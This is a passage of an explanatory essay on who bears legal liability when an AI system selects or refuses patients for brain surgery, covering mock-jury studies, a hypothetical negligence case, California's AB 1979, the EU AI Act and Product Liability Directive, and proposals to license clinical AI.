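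The paper links its results to the "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the researcher Madeline Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a machine absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the machine's reputation. The paper also cites a study by Awad and colleagues, which found that when a person and a machine shared control of a car and both made an error, people blamed the human driver more.

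A surgeon with a veto could easily end up in this position. In the experiments described earlier, clinicians who saw wrong AI advice reached the right answer at most half the time. If a hospital gives a surgeon three minutes to check each decision and then blames her for the errors she misses, it holds her responsible for a safeguard it had reason to expect would fail.

Blaming the surgeon is sometimes fair. She is trained to recognise an unsuitable operation, she meets the patient, and she can refuse to operate. If she failed to look at an available scan that plainly contradicted the AI's recommendation, she is at fault. How much blame she deserves depends partly on whether she had the information, time and authority to stop the operation. Whether anyone else pays also matters, because a maker that never pays for its program's errors has less reason to correct them.

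### Mock juries

Two experiments more closely resemble a trial because they asked members of the public to judge a doctor who used AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor's choice of treatment harmed a patient. Across versions of the case, the AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either followed or rejected the advice.

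When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for following it than for rejecting it, so following the AI could help a doctor's defence. When it recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They sided with the patient more often if an AI system had spotted the abnormality than if it had missed it too. They tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI raised false alarms.

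Neither experiment was about surgery or autonomous decisions, and reading a short case online is very different from hearing expert witnesses and debating with other jurors. But the results suggest that a surgeon who doubts an operation ordered by an AI may face less legal risk if she goes ahead with it. If she cancels it and the patient dies of the tumour, the family's lawyer can show the jury that the AI was right. If she operates and the patient dies in surgery, she can point out that the AI also chose to operate. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore add to automation bias.

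Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year* reports a 2024 survey in which 53.1% of US general surgeons said they had been sued at some point. The risk in any one year is much smaller, with 1.8% of physicians across all specialties saying they had been sued in the previous 12 months.

### An AI orders the operation and the patient dies

Suppose an AI system in a US hospital puts the woman with the probable glioblastoma on the operating list without a clinician's approval. A surgeon meets her that morning, obtains her consent and removes the tumour. She bleeds into the brain and dies. A laboratory then finds that the tumour was a lymphoma, a cancer that doctors usually treat with drugs after a biopsy.

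Her family could sue the surgeon, the hospital and the company that made the system. The outline below follows general principles of US law, which vary by state. As Michelle Mello said of AI prescribing, courts have not yet worked out who is liable in such cases.

Her death doesn't prove that anyone did wrong. Bleeding is a known risk of brain surgery. If the tumour had been a glioblastoma, the decision to operate might have been reasonable and the family might have no claim.

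The family would probably bring a negligence claim against the surgeon. They would have to prove that she owed the patient a duty of care, that she fell short of what a reasonably careful surgeon would have done, and that this caused the death and the family's losses. The duty would be easy to prove because she operated on the patient. The dispute would be about what the scan showed. If it showed clear signs of lymphoma, she couldn't defend herself by saying that the AI had chosen the patient. If experts agreed that it looked like a glioblastoma, the claim would probably fail.

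The cases between these are difficult because surgeons have no settled practice for checking a machine's decision. A court would have to decide whether a careful surgeon repeats the whole assessment or only looks for obvious mistakes. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* points out that the standard gets harder to define as machines make decisions that nobody programmed.

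The family might also claim that the patient's consent was invalid because nobody told her a machine had selected her. They would generally have to show that she, or a reasonable patient in her place, would have refused the operation if she had known. A jury might well believe this, since only 9% of Americans told Gallup they wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

**The hospital.** An employer is liable for its employees' negligence, so the hospital may have to pay if the surgeon was negligent. But this rule may not apply to the many US surgeons who aren't hospital employees, or to the machine's mistake, since software isn't an employee either. The family could instead claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it never tested the system on its own patients, ignored earlier errors or gave surgeons too little time for checks.

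The hospital could reply that it followed the maker's instructions and had no warning of the problem. This may be true. Reed and colleagues note that developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how customers will use them, and that users may never hear about those weaknesses, which makes it hard for a hospital to guard against them.

In a product liability claim against the maker, the family may not have to prove carelessness, but they do have to prove that a defect in the product caused the death. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product at all. Even if it does, one wrong answer is not necessarily a defect. If the maker accurately said that its system was right for 95% of patients, the woman may have been one of the other 5%. The family would need to show, for example, that the maker could have trained the system on more lymphomas at reasonable cost,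 or that it knew the system confused the two cancers and didn't warn anyone.

Another defence is the learned-intermediary doctrine, which lets the maker of a drug or device limit its liability by giving doctors adequate information about the risks, since doctors are expected to protect their patients. The doctrine fits decision support much better than autonomous decisions, which no doctor has approved, but the maker could argue that the operating surgeon was the intermediary. It could also argue that her failure to stop the operation was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the link between the defect and the death. If the system had passed the most demanding kind of federal device approval, federal law might block many of the family's state-law claims.

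| Defendant | What the family must prove | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | A careful surgeon would have stopped the operation | The scan looked like a glioblastoma, and no standard exists for checking the machine |
| Hospital | Its surgeon was negligent, or it chose or supervised the system carelessly | The surgeon is not an employee, and the hospital had no warning |
| Maker | A defect in the system caused the death | The system performed as described, or the surgeon should have caught the error |

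All three defences could succeed in the same case. Reed and colleagues cite legal scholars who call this an "accountability gap", in which an autonomous system's unpredictable behaviour can make it impossible to trace the harm to a particular person. It would be odd if the family were less likely to be compensated because a hospital had divided one decision among more parties.

### When the machine refuses an operation

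Wrong refusals can be even harder to prove. Suppose a system refuses surgery to a patient whose chance of surviving five years is 40% with surgery and 10% without it, and she dies within that time. Of every 100 patients like her, 90 die without surgery and 60 would have died even with it, so refusing surgery caused 30 of the 90 deaths, or one in three.

In an ordinary negligence claim, the family must show a probability above 50% that the refusal caused her death. Every family in the group would lose, even though the refusals killed 30 people in every 100. Some US states allow partial compensation for a lost chance of survival, which would help these families.

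This is a serious problem for the arrangement suggested earlier, in which the machine acts alone only when it turns patients away. Those are the decisions for which patients would find it hardest to get compensation. Prompt audits and a right to see a surgeon would matter more, because the threat of a lawsuit would put little pressure on the hospital.

### Doctors who fear paying for software

Doctors' organisations worry that courts will find the surgeon liable because nobody else is easy to sue. In Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026), a British organisation that defends doctors accused of malpractice warns that current UK law allows courts to hold doctors fully liable for harm caused by an AI system's errors. In one of its examples, a system wrongly recommends a higher dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the patient bleeds severely.

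The organisation wants the government to treat AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so that developers and manufacturers would share the liability. This would give patients another party to sue, but they would still have to prove a defect. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against hospitals in England, is preparing guidance on liability for AI.

### What California forbids

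California has dealt with the question partly by prohibiting the autonomous decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1979 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices may not use AI to:

- perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person
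- direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff to perform such a function

AI may still book appointments, send reminders, provide educational material and process payments, as long as the task doesn't need a professional licence. Trainees may use AI tools in a supervised course of study.

Deciding that a patient needs brain surgery requires a licence, so a California hospital could not let a system make that decision alone. The law allows decision support, in which a surgeon must sign each entry, but it apparently does not allow entries to take effect by default, even if a surgeon can override them.

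For decision support, providers must take "reasonable steps" to protect a clinician's independent judgment. The law firm Sheppard says this means preserving the clinician's ability to exercise judgment, while Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) says it means ensuring that the clinician exercises it. The difference matters when a surgeon signs 60 decisions an hour, because she can disagree with each one but is hardly exercising judgment. Neither firm mentions a minimum review time or a duty to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

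Medical boards can act against physicians who break the law, and licensing boards can seek court orders to stop unlicensed practice. These actions may prevent harm, but they don't compensate the woman's family. The family's lawyer could still use a breach of the law as evidence of the hospital's negligence.

Newsom vetoed a separate bill, AB 2575, that contained the protections clinicians most wanted. It would have banned retaliation against workers for relying or declining to rely on an AI system's output. It would also have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed such a system from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause of harm. This would have removed one of the maker's best defences in the hypothetical case.

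Holland & Knight report that Newsom objected to the bill's "solely based on" standard of evidence and to having the labor commissioner, who has no medical expertise, judge clinical standards. Both objections seem to concern the section on retaliation. Legislators could therefore reintroduce the rule on superseding causes by itself, and Newsom encouraged them to return to the bill's goals.

Another new law, SB 503, may help patients indirectly. From January 2027, it requires developers of clinical decision support to give customers a statement of the system's foreseeable risks and documents on its training data and performance. The law is meant to reduce bias, but if those documents showed that the system had been trained on few lymphomas, the hospital could no longer claim it had not been warned.

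### Oversight and product liability in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The degree of oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

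Software that decided who should have surgery would almost certainly be a high-risk medical device, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a clinician to approve each decision. A system that selected patients alone might comply if a trained surgeon monitored it and could reverse its choices in time. California would forbid the same arrangement. EU data protection law separately gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects, with exceptions, including one for explicit consent.

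*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For some other systems, the new date is 2 December 2027.

The new Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It removes several of the obstacles in the American hypothetical:

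- Software, including AI, counts as a product.
- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its link to the harm, provided the family shows that it is likely.
- The maker's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm.

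Under the last of these rules, the maker of the system that misjudged the lymphoma could not use the surgeon's failure to intervene to reduce what it owed the family. The surgeon could still be liable for her own negligence. California's AB 2575 would have introduced a similar rule.

The family would still have to prove that the system was defective, and a program that errs as rarely as its maker promised might not count as defective. The maker can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. A court can presume a defect if mandatory safety rules were breached, so Article 14 may eventually help patients, but a family can't rely on it for a medical device until August 2028.

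### A licence for the machine

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a US policy group, would allow states to permit what California forbids. It would create a new kind of healthcare provider, a company with a state licence to treat patients through AI. At the highest level, the company's AI could diagnose, treat, triage or prescribe without human supervision of each case, even for critical conditions. The bill excludes controlled drugs but not decisions about surgery, although a surgeon would still have to agree to operate.

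The bill would settle some of the questions in the hypothetical case. The company would owe the patient a professional duty, and its AI would have to meet the standard of a reasonably prudent human provider. The family could therefore sue the company much as they would sue a doctor, without having to argue about whether software is a product. The company would need malpractice insurance, with suggested coverage of $1 million per case and $3 million in total. It would also have to name a medical director, but that physician would not automatically be liable for what the AI did.

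Azra Bihorac, who helped develop the MySurgeryRisk calculator, writes in the essay *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) that legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions this year and that neither passed. The institute published a revised version in September.

The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238), a federal bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, is much narrower. It would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state had authorised it to do so and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the technology. It doesn't cover operations or settle who pays if a prescription harms someone.

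The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, opposes licensing AI as a physician, a position it set out in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. The AMA announced that its delegates had adopted policies in June 2026 under which AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker". Its AI governance framework of 13 October is more flexible. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that an AI system can earn authority for a clinical function through evidence and must keep performing well to retain it. Bihorac notes that the framework uses the word "licensure" only for permission to work in a defined role, not to practise medicine.

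| | Cicero Institute's model act | H.R. 238 | AMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI could do without approval of each case | Diagnose, treat, triage and prescribe | Prescribe drugs | Nothing under the June policy; the October framework ties authority to evidence |
| Who would authorise it | The state, with or without FDA clearance | The state and the FDA | No physician's licence; health systems define its role |
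| Who would answer for harm | The licensed company, with a limit on some damages at first | Not specified | The vendor for a defective product, others according to their control |

### The case for licensing and the replies

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act memo* (2026) mainly argues that shortages of doctors and long waits already harm patients, and that people will use AI for medical advice whatever the law says. It presents the choice as one between unregulated use outside the health system and regulated use within it. The argument is strong for prescription renewals and simple diagnoses, since many people already consult chatbots. It is much weaker for surgery, because a chatbot can't operate on patients, so refusing a licence wouldn't drive them to an unregulated alternative.

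Supporters can also argue that a human supervisor may make results worse. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a viewpoint article in *JAMA* which predicts that AI alone will probably do better at the thinking parts of medicine than doctors, with or without AI. Two of its authors have a commercial interest, as one runs an AI health company and the other founded a venture capital firm. The prediction could still be right, since a veto adds errors when the machine is good enough. But in the sepsis experiment described earlier, physicians who could override the AI did far better than the AI would have done alone. A state would need evidence for the particular machine and decision.

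The model act might not produce that evidence for surgery. The state would have to decide on a complete application within 90 days, or 120 if it needs an ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would receive a temporary licence on its own sworn statement that it met the requirements. A first licence would normally last two years. A system that handled 200 brain tumour patients a year would treat 400 in that time, and even if none were seriously harmed, this would rule out only rates of serious harm above about 0.75%. The state could limit the number of patients during this period, but the limits wouldn't cover consenting patients with life-threatening conditions who were referred by a physician, even though a wrong decision could harm them the most.

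Bihorac's main objection concerns accountability. A state can examine a physician, discipline her and ask her to explain a choice. Under the model act, it could fine the company or withdraw its licence, but software would have made the decision, and the act shields the only physician in the structure. She also argues that the act's limit on damages and its obstacles to new restrictions serve AI companies. Any rule that materially restricted what the AI could do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board whose members the governor appoints and can remove at will.

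Supporters could fairly reply that an injured patient needs compensation more than an explanation, and that an insured company is a better source of it than a software maker with three defences. But during the first licence, the act would limit damages for losses such as pain and suffering unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. Those losses may be most of a retired patient's claim, because she has no salary to lose. Insurance could also run out. If one flaw led to ten deaths and each family won $1 million, a policy with a total limit of $3 million would cover only three of the awards. The act says coverage should reflect the number of patients, so a state could demand more.

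Companies would have to keep a copy of each version of their system for two years, which would let investigators replay a decision. But in a state where patients have three years to sue, a company could delete the evidence a year before the deadline. The requirement also exempts components the company can't inspect, such as another firm's language model.

### The case against licensing and the replies

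The AMA's best argument is that each party should be responsible for what it controls. In Bihorac's summary of the AMA's liability brief of 29 October, developers should answer for what they design, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgment they can meaningfully exercise. In the hypothetical case, a surgeon who had no time to study the scan would bear little of the liability, and the hospital that gave her no time would bear more. This would keep her out of the moral crumple zone without excusing a surgeon who ignored an obvious error.

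Another AMA policy goes further and seeks laws that would shield doctors from lawsuits for rejecting an AI tool's advice or not using the tool. AMA delegates voted for it on 9 November, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such laws would correct the bias seen in the mock-jury experiments, where rejecting AI advice could count against a doctor. But absolute protection would also cover a surgeon who carelessly dismissed a correct warning. A better rule would protect doctors who had a good medical reason to disagree and had recorded it.

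Critics can also say that the AMA is protecting its members' work and income. The model act implies this when it says that regulation should protect public health and not "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". The AMA does have that interest, and AI companies have an interest in the act, but neither fact shows which proposal is safer for patients. The harder objection for the AMA is that keeping a physician in charge does nothing for patients who can't see one. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union that also represents nurses and other health workers, replies in *Healthcare workers warn* that autonomous AI would weaken patient protections and erode human relationships in care. That may be true for patients who could otherwise see a doctor, but it is less convincing for those who would otherwise see nobody.

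Some academics propose a compromise in which AI would be licensed much as doctors are, but for specific tasks. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* compares the supervision of doctors with that of licensed AI. Each hospital would decide which licensed functions an AI could perform there, just as it decides which operations a surgeon may perform. Developers would retest their models every year using updated tests, and a hospital could switch off a model that fell below its standard. Penn LDI has also published a proposal for a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, that would certify autonomous systems against a performance standard.

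A licence for one function, like Utah's separate approval for each group of drugs, suits surgery better than a general licence to practise. But it wouldn't determine who compensates the woman's family. A legislature would have to settle that separately, for example by making the company liable for the system's wrong decisions without proof of a defect and requiring enough insurance to cover a flaw that harms many patients at once. The company would then have to include the cost of expected errors in its price before it sold the system. If no insurer would cover a program that decides on brain surgery, hospitals could use that refusal to help judge the risk.
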